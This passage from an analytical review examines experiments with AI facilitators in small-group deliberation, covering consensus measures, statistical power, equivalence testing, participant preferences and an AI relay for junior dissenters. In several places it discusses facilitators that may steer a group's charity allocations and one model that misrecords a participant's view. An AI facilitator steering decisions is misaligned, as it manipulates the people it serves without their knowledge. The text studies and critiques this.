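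The tasks also differed in ways that made the hiring task easier. Córdova and colleagues told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and a $1.50 bonus gave them a reason to find that person, while the city task paid a flat fee. In the city task, everyone's brief favoured the same wrong option, whereas each member of a hiring group had information that favoured a different candidate, so one of the three started with reasons to argue for the right one. This difference in information seems likely to matter a lot, but the facilitators also used different models and methods, so we can't tell from these two experiments which difference was responsible.

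### Simulated groups that agree too easily

Groups can also agree more without becoming more accurate. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) had language models replay 100 group discussions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and decide which to turn over to test a rule such as "every card with a vowel has an even number on the back". If the cards show A, K, 4 and 7, the answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule.

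Shao replaced each person with an agent that started with the answer that person gave before the discussion. The agents then held a new discussion. All ran on the same DeepSeek model, in either its ordinary chat mode or a mode that reasons before answering.

A fifth of the people never posted a message, so the human rate of full agreement ranges from 24% to 57% depending on how the silent members are counted. In the 45 groups where everyone spoke, 51% of the human groups fully agreed by the end, compared with 85% of the simulated groups in chat mode and 96% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but another way of handling the silent members gave almost identical gaps.

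The puzzle has a right answer, so Shao could also distinguish groups that agreed on it from groups that agreed on a wrong one. The table gives percentages of all 100 groups and uses the strictest count for the human groups.

| | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11% | 13% |
| Chat mode | 54% | 32% |
| Reasoning mode | 84% | 12% |
| Chat mode, reworded puzzle | 37% | 43% |
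| Reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 25% | 74% |

The reworded puzzle replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the model could not recall a famous answer. In reasoning mode, the agents still agreed almost every time, but now they were usually wrong. The agreement rates alone, 96% and 99%, would not reveal this drop in accuracy. The reworded rule is also less natural, so the drop doesn't prove that the model had memorised the original.

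This result comes from one puzzle and mainly one model, though a second model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed more often than people did. In a small trial with five classroom groups discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, a topic with no correct answer, the agents converged less than the students had. Researchers who test a facilitator on simulated groups before recruiting people could therefore overestimate or underestimate its effect on agreement.

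### When agreement is evidence of good reasoning

Agreement is good evidence when people reach the same answer separately and from different information. Suppose there are three options, and each person independently has a 50% chance of picking the best one and a 25% chance of picking each of the others. If three people all pick the same option, the chance that it is the best one is

0.5³ / (0.5³ + 2 × 0.25³) = 80%.

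With five people it is 94%. But if one person chooses and the others copy, the chance stays at 50% however many people agree.

Shao showed this difference in a version of the replay. When the chat-mode agents couldn't see one another's messages, 31% of groups agreed, and 85% of those were right. When they could, 87% agreed, and 63% of those were right. Discussion raised the share of all groups that agreed on the right answer from 26% to 55%, but it made agreement a less reliable sign that the answer was correct.

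Keeping people apart does not help if they all start with the same misleading information. The five members of a city group could have unanimously chosen Myloria without talking to each other. Agents that run on the same model may share its mistakes, so their separate answers aren't fully independent either.

Agreement after a discussion can also be good evidence if the members can check the answer. Someone who sees why the 7 matters in the card puzzle can explain it, and the others can follow the logic themselves, so it matters much less that they heard the answer from someone else. But people don't always check. Of the 24 human groups that agreed under Shao's strictest count, 13 agreed on a wrong answer.

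The charity groups had neither advantage. Their members had the same information, talked before they submitted their final splits, and gained influence over the donation by agreeing. There was no correct answer to check their splits against. A high consensus score shows that the members' final splits were similar, but it is almost no evidence of how well they reasoned.

### Measuring reasoning without a correct answer

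Political scientists measure group reasoning with the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which compares how much people agree about what to do with how much they agree about the reasons. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 19 public forums. Participants privately rate around 20 to 40 statements about an issue and rank a short list of options, before and after they deliberate. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation between their ratings of the statements and another between their rankings of the options. The closer these two correlations are, the better the pair's preferences match their reasons.

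Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives a formula that amounts to

DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |r − p|,

where r is a pair's correlation on reasons, p is their correlation on options, and the average covers every pair in the group. Here are two invented groups of three:

| | Pair 1 (reasons, options) | Pair 2 (reasons, options) | Pair 3 (reasons, options) | DRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
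| Divided group | 0.8, 0.7 | −0.2, −0.3 | −0.2, −0.3 | 0.8 |
| Unanimous group | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.2, 1.0 | −0.6 |

In the divided group, two people agree and the third disagrees with both, but everyone's preferences follow from their views. In the unanimous group, everyone ranks the options identically, although they share few reasons for doing so. Some of them may have gone along with the rest. An agreement score would be much higher for the unanimous group.

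One of the 19 forums was a citizens' jury of 12 people in Queensland, Australia, who considered the future of a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. They rated statements about matters such as erosion and tourism, and ranked five options, from sealing the road to closing it. Before deliberating, the jurors agreed more about the considerations than about what to do. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this to misleading claims from both sides of the public debate. The jury's index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. In one Swedish study, it improved substantially in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only completed the surveys.

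The index should be good at detecting a facilitator that pressures people towards an option without changing their minds about the reasons, because the two correlations would move apart. It would be much worse at detecting one that changed both reasons and preferences together, and Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the index would rise if people conformed on both. The index also doesn't measure whether the reasons are good, so five people who all put nightlife first and therefore all choose Myloria could score very well.

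An older approach is to score the discussion itself for how well people justify their views, respect one another and respond to opposing arguments. These scores may not be enough, because polite and well-argued discussion doesn't guarantee a large gain in DRI. In Flechtner's study, discussions among five AI agents scored an average of 2.94 for quality on a scale from 0 to 4, almost the same as the 2.98 for a human forum. But even when the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, their DRI rose by only about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in human citizens' assemblies. The confidence intervals for the two gains overlap, and the agents began with much more similar views, which left them less to work out.

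The same caution applies to *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), which reports a four-day experiment in which 221 students took part in online discussions with or without AI participants. Without AI, 63% of students received no reply, compared with 27% when generic AI agents took part and 21% when the agents had personas based on real people. Some of those replies may have come from the agents. The students' own comments also became more varied with AI, with their average similarity falling from 0.40 to about 0.30. A wider range of ideas gives a group more to reason with, as GPT-4o's extra facts did in the city task. But reply rates and similarity scores don't measure whether the students used those ideas well.

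Parisi and colleagues could add a short version of the DRI to a future charity study. Members would rate a dozen statements before and after each discussion, such as "urgent needs should come before long-term ones" or "helping people matters more than protecting wildlife". If a facilitator lowered the share for the women's charity without changing how people rated the statements, anchoring or social pressure would be a more likely cause than persuasion. The index for a single group would be very noisy because a correlation between two strict rankings of three charities can take only four values. Averaging over a couple of hundred groups, as many as Study 2 had, would greatly reduce the noise.

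## What can a null result rule out?

Facilitators made no significant difference to consensus scores in the charity study. This null result could mean that the facilitators barely affected agreement. It could also mean that the study had too few groups, or too much random variation between groups, to detect the facilitators' effect.

| | Score before | Score after | Average gain | Standard error of gain |
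|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator (Study 2) | 51.8 | 80.7 | 28.9 | 2.2 |
| Summarization facilitator (Study 2) | 50.4 | 82.2 | 31.8 | 2.0 |
| Principles facilitator (Study 2) | 51.1 | 77.5 | 26.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 mini (Study 1) | 50.2 | 67.5 | 17.3 | 4.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (Study 1) | 43.9 | 71.8 | 27.9 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Study 1) | 44.2 | 70.5 | 26.2 | 4.2 |

In the study by Parisi and colleagues, only the groups with the summarization facilitator had a larger average gain than the groups without a facilitator. This doesn't support their statement that the effects of facilitation were "consistently positive". Groups with the principles facilitator were ahead of the unfacilitated groups by 3.3 points in the first round, but behind by 3.8 in the second and 7.2 in the third. Groups with GPT-5 mini gained 11.6 points less than the unfacilitated groups, a gap that would have a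 p-value of about 0.01 in a simple test. These two sets of groups came from different samples of people, so the gap is poor evidence that GPT-5 mini made agreement harder.

### How large could the effect be?

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. Groups with the summarization facilitator gained 2.9 points more than groups without one. If we treat the conditions as independent, the published standard errors give an interval from −2.9 to 8.7. The facilitator could therefore have increased the average gain by almost a third or reduced it by a tenth. For the principles facilitator, the difference was −2.5 points, with an interval from −8.3 to 3.3.

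The same groups went through all three conditions, so the conditions weren't independent. If groups that gained a lot in one round also tended to gain a lot in the others, the correct intervals are narrower. The paper doesn't report this correlation, but it would have to exceed about 0.75 to make the summarization result significant at the 5% level. A correlation that high seems unlikely, since each round had different charities.

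The first round is a useful check because no group had yet seen another condition. Groups with the summarization facilitator gained 29.6 points, compared with 25.1 for groups without a facilitator. But they started 7.8 points lower, which left them more room to improve, and they still finished 3.3 points lower. Judging from the standard errors, a group that started one point lower typically finished about half a point lower. A group that started 7.8 points lower would therefore finish about 3.9 points lower without a facilitator, so the facilitator's apparent advantage shrinks from 4.5 points to about 0.6.

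### Were there enough groups?

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Parisi and colleagues aimed for 80% power, and calculated the number of groups they needed as

G = (z₁ + z₂)² / d²,

rounded up. Here d is the size of the effect divided by the standard deviation of the difference between two conditions. The value of z₁ depends on how strict the significance test is, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power.

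Study 2 was meant to detect an effect of d = 0.19, with the 5% significance level divided between two comparisons, which makes z₁ 2.24. The paper's formula then gives a required sample of 264 groups, and 225 completed the study. Study 1 was meant to detect d = 0.35 across three comparisons, so z₁ is 2.39 and it needed 86 groups but had 68.

Dropouts probably explain the shortfall. The 258 people recruited for Study 1 would make exactly 86 groups of three, and the 796 recruited for Study 2 would make 265, so recruitment seems to have left no margin for groups that lost a member. The shortfall reduced power to about 69% in Study 1 and 73% in Study 2. This loss is modest, and 225 groups would have been enough if Study 2 had tested only one facilitator.

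The size of the effect they were looking for matters more. In Study 2, an effect of d = 0.19 corresponds to about 8.4 points on the consensus score, again treating the conditions as independent. In the group that divided its money between two animal charities and homes for orphans, moving Alligator halfway towards the other two members would have raised the score from 82 to 93. A facilitator would need to change the average group's score by nearly that much for Study 2 to detect the effect reliably. Detecting a true effect of 2.9 points with 80% power would take about 2,200 groups.

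Study 1 was even less sensitive and could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more between models. Groups with Haiku gained 10.6 points more than groups with GPT-5 mini, with an interval from −0.9 to 22.1. The choice of model could therefore have a large effect on agreement that Study 1 missed.

Parisi and colleagues could get more precise estimates from their existing data by using each group's opening score to predict its final score and then comparing the conditions, instead of subtracting one score from the other. The published standard errors suggest that this would reduce the uncertainty in the summarization comparison by about as much as adding 100 groups. The estimated effect would be about 2.1 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 6.9.

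### Too little room to improve

At least half of the unfacilitated discussions in Study 2 ended with a perfect score of 100, which no facilitator could have raised (a ceiling effect). If half the groups would score 100 without a facilitator, and a facilitator added ten points to each of the remaining groups' scores, the average would rise by only five.

The average final score without a facilitator was 80.7, so even a perfect facilitator could have added only 19.3 points. The 8.4-point effect that Study 2 was designed to detect is more than 40% of that. Some of those 19.3 points may not reflect disagreement, because a group can score badly when its members nearly agree on equal shares.

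Parisi and colleagues acknowledge the ceiling and note that the fixed five-minute discussion prevented them from studying how quickly groups agreed. A facilitator that got a group to the same split in two minutes instead of four would be useful in a short meeting but would not change the score.

A ceiling on scores hides improvements much better than it hides harm, because a group that would have scored 100 can still score lower. The principles facilitator may have harmed some groups. Its median final score was 96.6, but a quarter of its discussions ended at about 57 or lower, compared with 72 or lower without a facilitator. It often questioned early agreement, so it may have kept some groups talking until time ran out. The average difference is too uncertain to establish that this facilitator lowered scores, but a ceiling can't explain why its groups did slightly worse.

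### Null results on the hidden-profile tasks

In the city task, 23% of the 70 groups with GPT-4o succeeded, compared with 31% of the 70 groups without a facilitator. With so few groups, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's effect runs from about 23 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The published p-value of 0.42 comes from a single test of all four conditions and doesn't narrow that range.

Alsobay and colleagues chose their sample size to give them a 70% chance of detecting a difference of two in the number of facts that groups mentioned, their preregistered main outcome. Whether a group picks the right city is a much cruder measure, because each group contributes only a yes or a no. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 31% to 41%, they would have needed about 360 groups (1,800 people) per condition. With 70 groups per condition, they could reliably detect only a rise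 to about 54%.

That would be about as large as the 24-percentage-point improvement in the hiring task. The city experiment's interval has an upper limit of 7 points, so it rules out a benefit that large for its own task and facilitator. It doesn't rule out a benefit of 5 points, which an organisation that makes hundreds of decisions a year might pay for.

Two experiments don't necessarily disagree just because one result is significant and the other isn't. The 95% interval for the hiring experiment runs from about 4 to 44 points and overlaps slightly with the one for the city experiment. Comparing the effects directly is more informative. The two estimates differ by about 32 points, with an interval from 7 to 57, so the effects probably did differ, although the different scoring rules may explain part of the gap.

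The hiring experiment also produced a null result. The private and shared facilitators had identical success rates. Córdova and colleagues say only that the two performed equally "in our sample". With just 46 groups in each condition, either facilitator could still be better by up to about 20 percentage points.

### Effects that cancel out

A precise null result for an average can hide large effects on individual groups. Suppose a facilitator raises the share going to the women's charity by ten points in half of the groups and lowers it by ten points in the other half. The average shift is zero, although the facilitator changed every group's decision. Adding more groups would only make researchers more certain that the average is zero.

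If a facilitator gives extra weight to whoever speaks first, a study could easily find no average effect. Some first speakers want more money for women and some want less, so their influence would cancel out across many groups. The members of any one group would still have good reason to complain that the first speaker had too much influence on their decision.

The results on consensus may also include some cancellation. In Study 2, the average gain across the two facilitators was 29.1 points, almost the same as the 28.9 points without a facilitator. But consensus rose 5.4 points more with the summarization facilitator than with the principles facilitator, with an interval from −0.2 to 11.0. That is the largest difference between any two conditions in Study 2, and pooling the facilitators would remove it.

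Facilitation may also help some people more than others. Without a facilitator, participants who said they cared about the outcome tended to be in groups whose agreement improved less, though Parisi and colleagues describe this correlation as only marginally significant. They interpret it as a sign that the lack of a facilitator held these participants back. To support that, they would need to show that the correlation is weaker in the same people's facilitated rounds, because people who care more may be harder to move with or without a facilitator.

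Researchers can compare how much decisions vary between groups to look for effects that cancel out. If group allocations to a charity normally have a standard deviation of 15 points, random pushes of ten points up or down would raise it to about 18. A facilitator that encourages compromise would lower it by bringing high groups down and low groups up. Detecting a rise from 15 to 18 would take roughly 230 groups per condition, three times as many as discussed each charity in the study.

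### How to show that an effect is small

Researchers often treat a null result as proof that nothing happened. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. The charity study's abstract contains a milder version of this mistake. It correctly reports that facilitation "did not significantly improve" consensus, but then says agreement "remained unchanged".

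No statistical test can show that an effect is exactly zero. As *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, researchers can instead test whether it is too small to matter. They must first choose the smallest effect that would matter, called the smallest effect size of interest. In studies of lower back pain, for example, researchers use a difference of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, because that is where patients start to describe themselves as "slightly better" rather than "equal".

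An equivalence test then uses this value as a margin on both sides of zero. The most common version consists of two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data are incompatible with a true effect at or above the upper margin, and the other tests whether they are incompatible with one at or below the lower margin. If both are significant at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

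In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) illustrate the difference with heart rates, treating a gap of up to three beats per minute as unimportant. In one example, two small groups don't differ significantly (p = 0.28), but an equivalence test can't rule out a larger gap, so the data are inconclusive. In another, the difference is again not significant, but there are enough measurements to rule out a larger gap. Reporting only "no significant difference" would make these two results look the same.

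In the charity study, the 90% interval is −2.0 to 7.8 for the summarization facilitator and −7.4 to 2.4 for the principles facilitator.

| Smallest effect that matters | Summarization facilitator | Principles facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 8.4 points | Equivalent to no facilitator | Equivalent to no facilitator |
| 10 points | Equivalent to no facilitator | Equivalent to no facilitator |

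The middle row uses the effect that Study 2 was designed to detect, which Parisi and colleagues call "small but meaningful". Their null result is more informative than it looks, because it rules out effects of that size in either direction. But the summarization facilitator passes the test only narrowly, with a p-value of about 0.03, and would fail if the threshold were corrected for two comparisons. The result also depends on treating the conditions as independent. Lakens gives a formula for repeated measurements, but it requires the correlation between a group's results in different conditions, which is missing.

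Someone could also reasonably say that five points matter. Ruling out an effect of that size would take about 675 groups, three times as many as Study 2 had, even if the true effect were zero. Researchers should therefore choose the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can always find one wide enough to pass. When there is no practical or theoretical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the researchers have the resources to study. This shows what the study can rule out, but a charity that loses money has no reason to accept a margin based on a research budget.

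Liu and colleagues say that their self-learned facilitator "preserves" performance compared with facilitators that used expert-written prompts, while taking about 25% fewer turns. To support a claim like this, researchers need to rule out a meaningful loss in performance, but not an improvement. Liu and colleagues compared 154 new groups with 144 groups from an earlier stage of the project and didn't randomly assign groups between the two stages, so even a very narrow interval could reflect a difference between the participants rather than the facilitators.

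### Designing a better test of steering

The same reasoning applies to the charities whose averages didn't shift significantly. With about 75 discussions per condition and a standard deviation of 15 points, even a charity whose average didn't change would have a 95% interval of almost five points either side of zero. The experiment therefore can't show that facilitators had no effect on these charities.

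A better test would give every group the same three charities, including the Global Fund for Women, to remove the variation caused by different rivals. Each group would have only one discussion, with or without a summarization facilitator, so nothing could carry over from an earlier round. The researchers would use a pilot study to find charities that people disagree about, so that discussion has room to make a difference.

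Before collecting data, they would name the women's charity's final share as the main outcome and publish the analysis plan. They would analyse group averages and adjust for each group's opening average. If opening and final averages correlate at 0.7, this adjustment roughly halves the number of groups they need.

They would then have to decide how much steering is acceptable, and the people whose money is at stake should have a say. The table gives the number of groups per condition needed for an 80% chance of ruling out a shift as large as the margin, assuming the true shift is zero and group allocations have a standard deviation of 15 points.

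| Margin | Without adjusting for opening allocations | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 155 | 80 |
| 3 percentage points | 430 | 220 |
| 2 percentage points | 965 | 490 |
| 1 percentage point | 3,850 | 1,970 |

A three-point margin looks feasible. If 15% of groups dropped out, as in Study 2, the researchers would need to recruit about 260 groups per condition, or 1,560 people in total. Paying them $15 an hour for a 20-minute session would cost about $7,800, slightly more than the charity study gave away. Ruling out a one-point shift would cost about nine times as much.

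The researchers should report all three charities, because a facilitator could leave the women's share alone while moving money between the other two. To conclude that no charity shifted by three points or more, they would need all three 90% intervals to lie inside the margin. Passing all three tests is harder than passing one, so keeping an 80% chance of success would take somewhat more than 220 groups per condition. They should also compare the spread of the allocations, in case the facilitator pushes different groups in opposite directions.

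With 220 groups per condition, the same experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point shift and would almost certainly detect one of 5.5 points. A true shift of one or two points could still produce an inconclusive result, which the researchers should report as such instead of calling the facilitator neutral.

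## Why do participants prefer facilitation that did not raise agreement?

People may want more from a facilitator than agreement. In Study 2 of the charity experiment, Parisi and colleagues report that participants significantly preferred having a facilitator, although consensus scores were about the same with and without one. In Study 1, where every round had a facilitator, participants preferred Gemini and GPT-5 mini to Claude Haiku.

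Participants tried all three conditions before comparing them, and the facilitators had neutral labels such as "Facilitator 1". Parisi and colleagues then sorted the reasons participants wrote in Study 2 into themes.

| Preferred condition | Most common reason | Next most common |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization facilitator | Recaps and coordination (141) | Inclusion (90) |
| Principles facilitator | Useful questions (134) | Inclusion (106) |
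| No facilitator | The group already agreed (239) | Good outcome (112) |

One participant liked that the summarization facilitator set out who agreed, who didn't and why. Another said the principles facilitator's questions "prompted us to think deeper". A consensus score can't measure these benefits, because a recap can make a discussion easier to follow without bringing participants' allocations closer together.

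### How strong was the preference?

The counts in the table are hard to reconcile with a strong preference for facilitation. If each count is a number of people, and each person chose one favourite, at least 239 of the 675 participants (35%) preferred no facilitator, and at most 65% preferred one of the two facilitators. People choosing at random would have picked a facilitator 67% of the time, because two of the three options were facilitators. The two facilitators also couldn't both have been more popular than no facilitator, because that would take more than 717 people.

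The conflict disappears if the counts are of mentions, and some people's answers contributed several. Parisi and colleagues call them "code counts", which could mean counts of mentions or of people. The published survey omits the question that asked people to choose a favourite, so readers can't use its wording to tell which.

Parisi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted the groups in which at least two members had the same favourite, and they take this as a sign that group members can share a preference. But when three people each choose among three options at random, at least two will pick the same one 78% of the time.

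Preferences also varied with how much participants cared how the allocations were decided, which they rated before the first round. Those who gave higher ratings were less likely to prefer no facilitator (r = −0.32) and more likely to prefer the principles facilitator (r = 0.22). These correlations account for about 10% and 5% of the variation in preferences. Parisi and colleagues conclude that invested people want more active support. That seems plausible, since someone who wants to finish quickly is unlikely to want a facilitator that keeps asking for reasons. But people who say they care about the task may also be more positive about whatever the researchers have built.

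### People may have been rating the facilitator, not the discussion

After every round, participants rated the discussion on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings show no advantage for facilitation.

| | No facilitator | Summarization | Principles | GPT-5 mini | Gemini | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the outcome | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Felt heard and understood | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
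| Group worked together effectively | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Model made the discussion more productive | – | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Facilitator's messages per discussion | 0 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Members' messages per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 12.4 |

The first three columns of figures come from Study 2 and the last three from Study 1. An average of 4.5 leaves little room to improve, so these ratings could miss a small benefit that people notice when they compare rounds directly. But with 675 people per condition, the ratings are precise enough that an average gain of more than about 0.1 points in feeling heard is unlikely.

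Another possible explanation is that participants gave Haiku less credit because it posted only two messages. It was the least popular model in Study 1, and people rated it much lower for productivity. Yet its discussions had the highest average ratings for satisfaction, feeling heard and working together. Those differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign in the ratings that people disliked the discussions.

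This would be a problem for anyone who chooses a facilitator by popularity. Haiku came closest to following the instruction to speak rarely. When a facilitator stays silent because the group is doing well, participants have no comments from it to praise.

Participants also wanted different changes to the summarization facilitator. Their comments included 71 requests for fewer interruptions and 39 for more active guidance, such as concrete options. To keep the facilitator neutral, its prompt barred it from suggesting allocations. Offering more guidance would probably please some users but also give the facilitator more ways to steer them.

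Novelty may also explain some of the preference, as Parisi and colleagues acknowledge. Participants could tell that the study was about AI facilitators, and in the final survey the researchers asked them to explain their "preference and experiences with the LLM mediator", which encourages people to find something to say about it. Teams might feel differently after using the same facilitator every day for six months.

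### Is the feeling of inclusion an illusion?

Parisi and colleagues use the term "illusion of inclusion" to mean that participants praised the facilitators for including everyone, although neither the ratings nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. In their abstract, they call inclusion the primary reason people gave for preferring a facilitator. This is true only if the mentions for both facilitators are added together, for a total of 196. For each facilitator separately, inclusion came second, behind recaps for one and questions for the other.

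To measure how evenly members participated, the researchers counted the messages each of the three members posted and calculated the variance of those counts. A variance of 0 means everyone posted equally often. The variance averaged 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarization facilitator and 2.14 with the principles facilitator.

The principles facilitator chose "invite quiet voices" as its strategy 252 times in 225 discussions, although it didn't always send a message afterwards. The small drop in variance from 2.22 to 2.14 isn't evidence that this worked, because variance also tends to fall when people post fewer messages, and members posted about one fewer message per discussion with either facilitator. They also had more to read, since the summarization facilitator wrote 59% of all the words in its discussions.

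These results are less precise than the word "unchanged" suggests. If the conditions are treated as independent, the published standard errors give a 95% interval from −0.66 to 0.50 for the principles facilitator's effect on the variance, so the facilitator could have reduced inequality by almost a third or increased it by almost a quarter. The estimated loss of one message is also uncertain, with an interval from about 2.1 fewer messages to 0.1 more.

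More importantly, there was little inequality to remove. If each of the 15 messages in an unfacilitated discussion had come from a randomly chosen member, the variance would have averaged at least

15 × ⅓ × ⅔ ≈ 3.3.

The real groups averaged 2.22, so their members shared the conversation more evenly than chance would predict. This makes sense in groups of three, where people tend to answer one another and a silent member is easy to notice. Some groups surely had someone who barely spoke, but in the average group a facilitator had little imbalance to correct. A committee of twelve with two dominant members would be a much better test of whether a facilitator can even out participation.

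### Being heard without equal turns

Message counts are also a poor measure of who was heard, because someone can change the decision with one message or post ten that everyone ignores. When participants wrote that a facilitator "made sure everyone was heard", they may have meant that it asked for each person's view and acknowledged the answer, which the facilitators often did.

In the discussion about two animal charities and homes for orphans, Badger had typed only "hi" when Gemini asked Badger and Alligator by name for their preferences. Both replied within half a minute. They might have done so without being asked, but Gemini did invite them, and a participant who remembered that as inclusive would be right.

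People can do this for one another, too. In one group without a facilitator, Lion in effect took on the role, opening by asking how to divide the money, checking what Bear's split meant, and later proposing the split that everyone accepted. This may be why people felt just as heard without an AI. Those who preferred no facilitator didn't mention inclusion as a reason, but few people would think to give that as a reason for preferring no facilitator.

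An invitation to speak can still give a participant a false impression of influence. GPT-5 mini, for example, repeatedly addressed Swan by name but then recorded Swan's preference wrongly. Inclusion in a stronger sense means that a person's view has a fair chance of affecting the result. Message counts and participants' feelings cannot show whether it had that chance.

Parisi and colleagues recommend measuring influence directly in future work, and they could make a start with their existing data. Before the first round, participants rated how much they try to avoid conflict and negotiation in groups. Researchers could pick out the most conflict-averse member of each group and estimate w in

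F = wa + (1 − w)b + other influences,

where F is a charity's final average share, a is that member's opening share and b is the average opening share of the other two. If all three members have equal influence, w is one third. If w is 0.2 without a facilitator and 0.3 with one, the facilitator has given the cautious member more say, even if that person posted no more messages. If w stays at 0.2 while the member reports feeling more included, "illusion" would be a fair description.

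### No published evidence of greater trust

Parisi and colleagues make the more worrying claim, in their abstract and discussion, that participants reported trusting the process more in the same conditions where the facilitators steered the outcome. If so, participants trusted the process more when they had more reason to check it.

But none of the published survey questions is about trust. The closest is about whether people felt comfortable having the model in the discussion. Only participants who had just had a facilitator answered it, so their answers can't show that they trusted the process more than they would have without one. Participants in every condition rated their satisfaction, whether they felt heard and how well they worked together, and those ratings were no higher with a facilitator.

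Parisi and colleagues may have inferred trust from people's preferences, but someone can prefer a facilitator for its useful recaps and still doubt that it is neutral. To support the claim, they would need to ask participants after every round whether they agree with the statement "I trust that the discussion led to a fair decision." It would also help to tell participants how the women's charity's share shifted and ask again, because people can't take a facilitator's possible influence into account if they never learn about it.

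### When real inclusion rises but the feeling doesn't

Alsobay and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern when groups of five chose a host city. Groups with GPT-4o were more likely to hear a new fact from every member, but there was no significant difference in how much people felt they had contributed or influenced the decision. These ratings were high in every condition, so someone who had added nothing new could still feel they had contributed.

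On a scale from 1 to 5, groups rated GPT-4o 0.41 points higher than the human facilitators for encouraging people to share information and 0.59 points higher for summarising. They also rated it 0.38 points more distracting, perhaps because its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the human facilitators.

Participants reacted differently to the facilitator calling on people by name. One wrote that it "reminded me to start sharing more", while another felt pressured and singled out. The same message can therefore increase someone's participation and make them less comfortable, and a single question about inclusion would not measure both effects.

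When Alsobay and colleagues asked people what facilitation they would want if they repeated the task, most tended to choose whatever they had just had, including no facilitator. Familiarity could explain much of this, because each person had tried only one condition and the question began by reminding them which one. It can't explain the charity study's results in the same way, because those participants had tried everything they were comparing. But a company that installs an AI facilitator and then asks employees whether they want to keep it may learn mostly that they have got used to it.

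### Speaking through an AI

Feeling heard matters most to people who take a risk by disagreeing. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this with 96 Korean participants in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", assigned at random, and chose a candidate for promotion in one task and a contractor in the other. The instructions led the seniors to favour a safe option and the junior a bold one. The junior believed the seniors would decide on a bonus afterwards, although everyone received the same pay.

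Each group did one task without AI and one with GPT-4o, which posted every eight messages and argued gently against the majority. In half of the groups, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this, so the seniors there couldn't tell whether an objection came from the AI or from their colleague.

| Juniors' averages | No AI | AI counterarguments only | With relayed messages |
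|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The relay was supposed to protect juniors, but with it they felt more marginalised and less psychologically safe, meaning less able to disagree without being punished for it. Interviews suggest why. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. A junior had expected the AI to win more recognition for their opinion and felt "a little intimidated" when it didn't. Others found it hard to make a timely point when the AI wouldn't speak for another eight messages.

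In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and Lee (2026) summarise the same experiment as showing that the relay increased participation. The full results support this only weakly. Juniors sent about as many messages as before. They typed 23% more characters than juniors without AI, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

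The drop in psychological safety is better supported, but it comes from only 12 juniors who used the relay. The published p-value is below 0.001, but the statistical model assumes that juniors' and seniors' ratings are equally variable, and juniors' ratings of the overall experience were more spread out. With 72 seniors and 24 juniors in the data, this assumption may make the juniors' results look more precise than they are.

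Juniors liked the version where the AI only argued against the majority, and one said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing. But groups still chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time across all conditions. As in the charity study, people could value an AI's contribution even when there was no sign that it helped their group reach the result they wanted.

The relay and the charity facilitators differ in who gets credit for an idea. Gemini's recaps attributed proposals to Bear or Alligator by name, so members could see that their contributions had been included. The relay hid that an idea came from the junior, who then watched the seniors dismiss it as a machine's. Lee and colleagues could test whether this explains the harm by telling the seniors that some of the AI's messages contain a member's views. If the seniors then took the messages more seriously and juniors felt safer,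 the problem was probably that the ideas seemed to come from the AI. But in a group with one junior, the seniors might guess whose views they were, and the relay would then offer little protection.

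## Do AI mediators steer groups in other settings?

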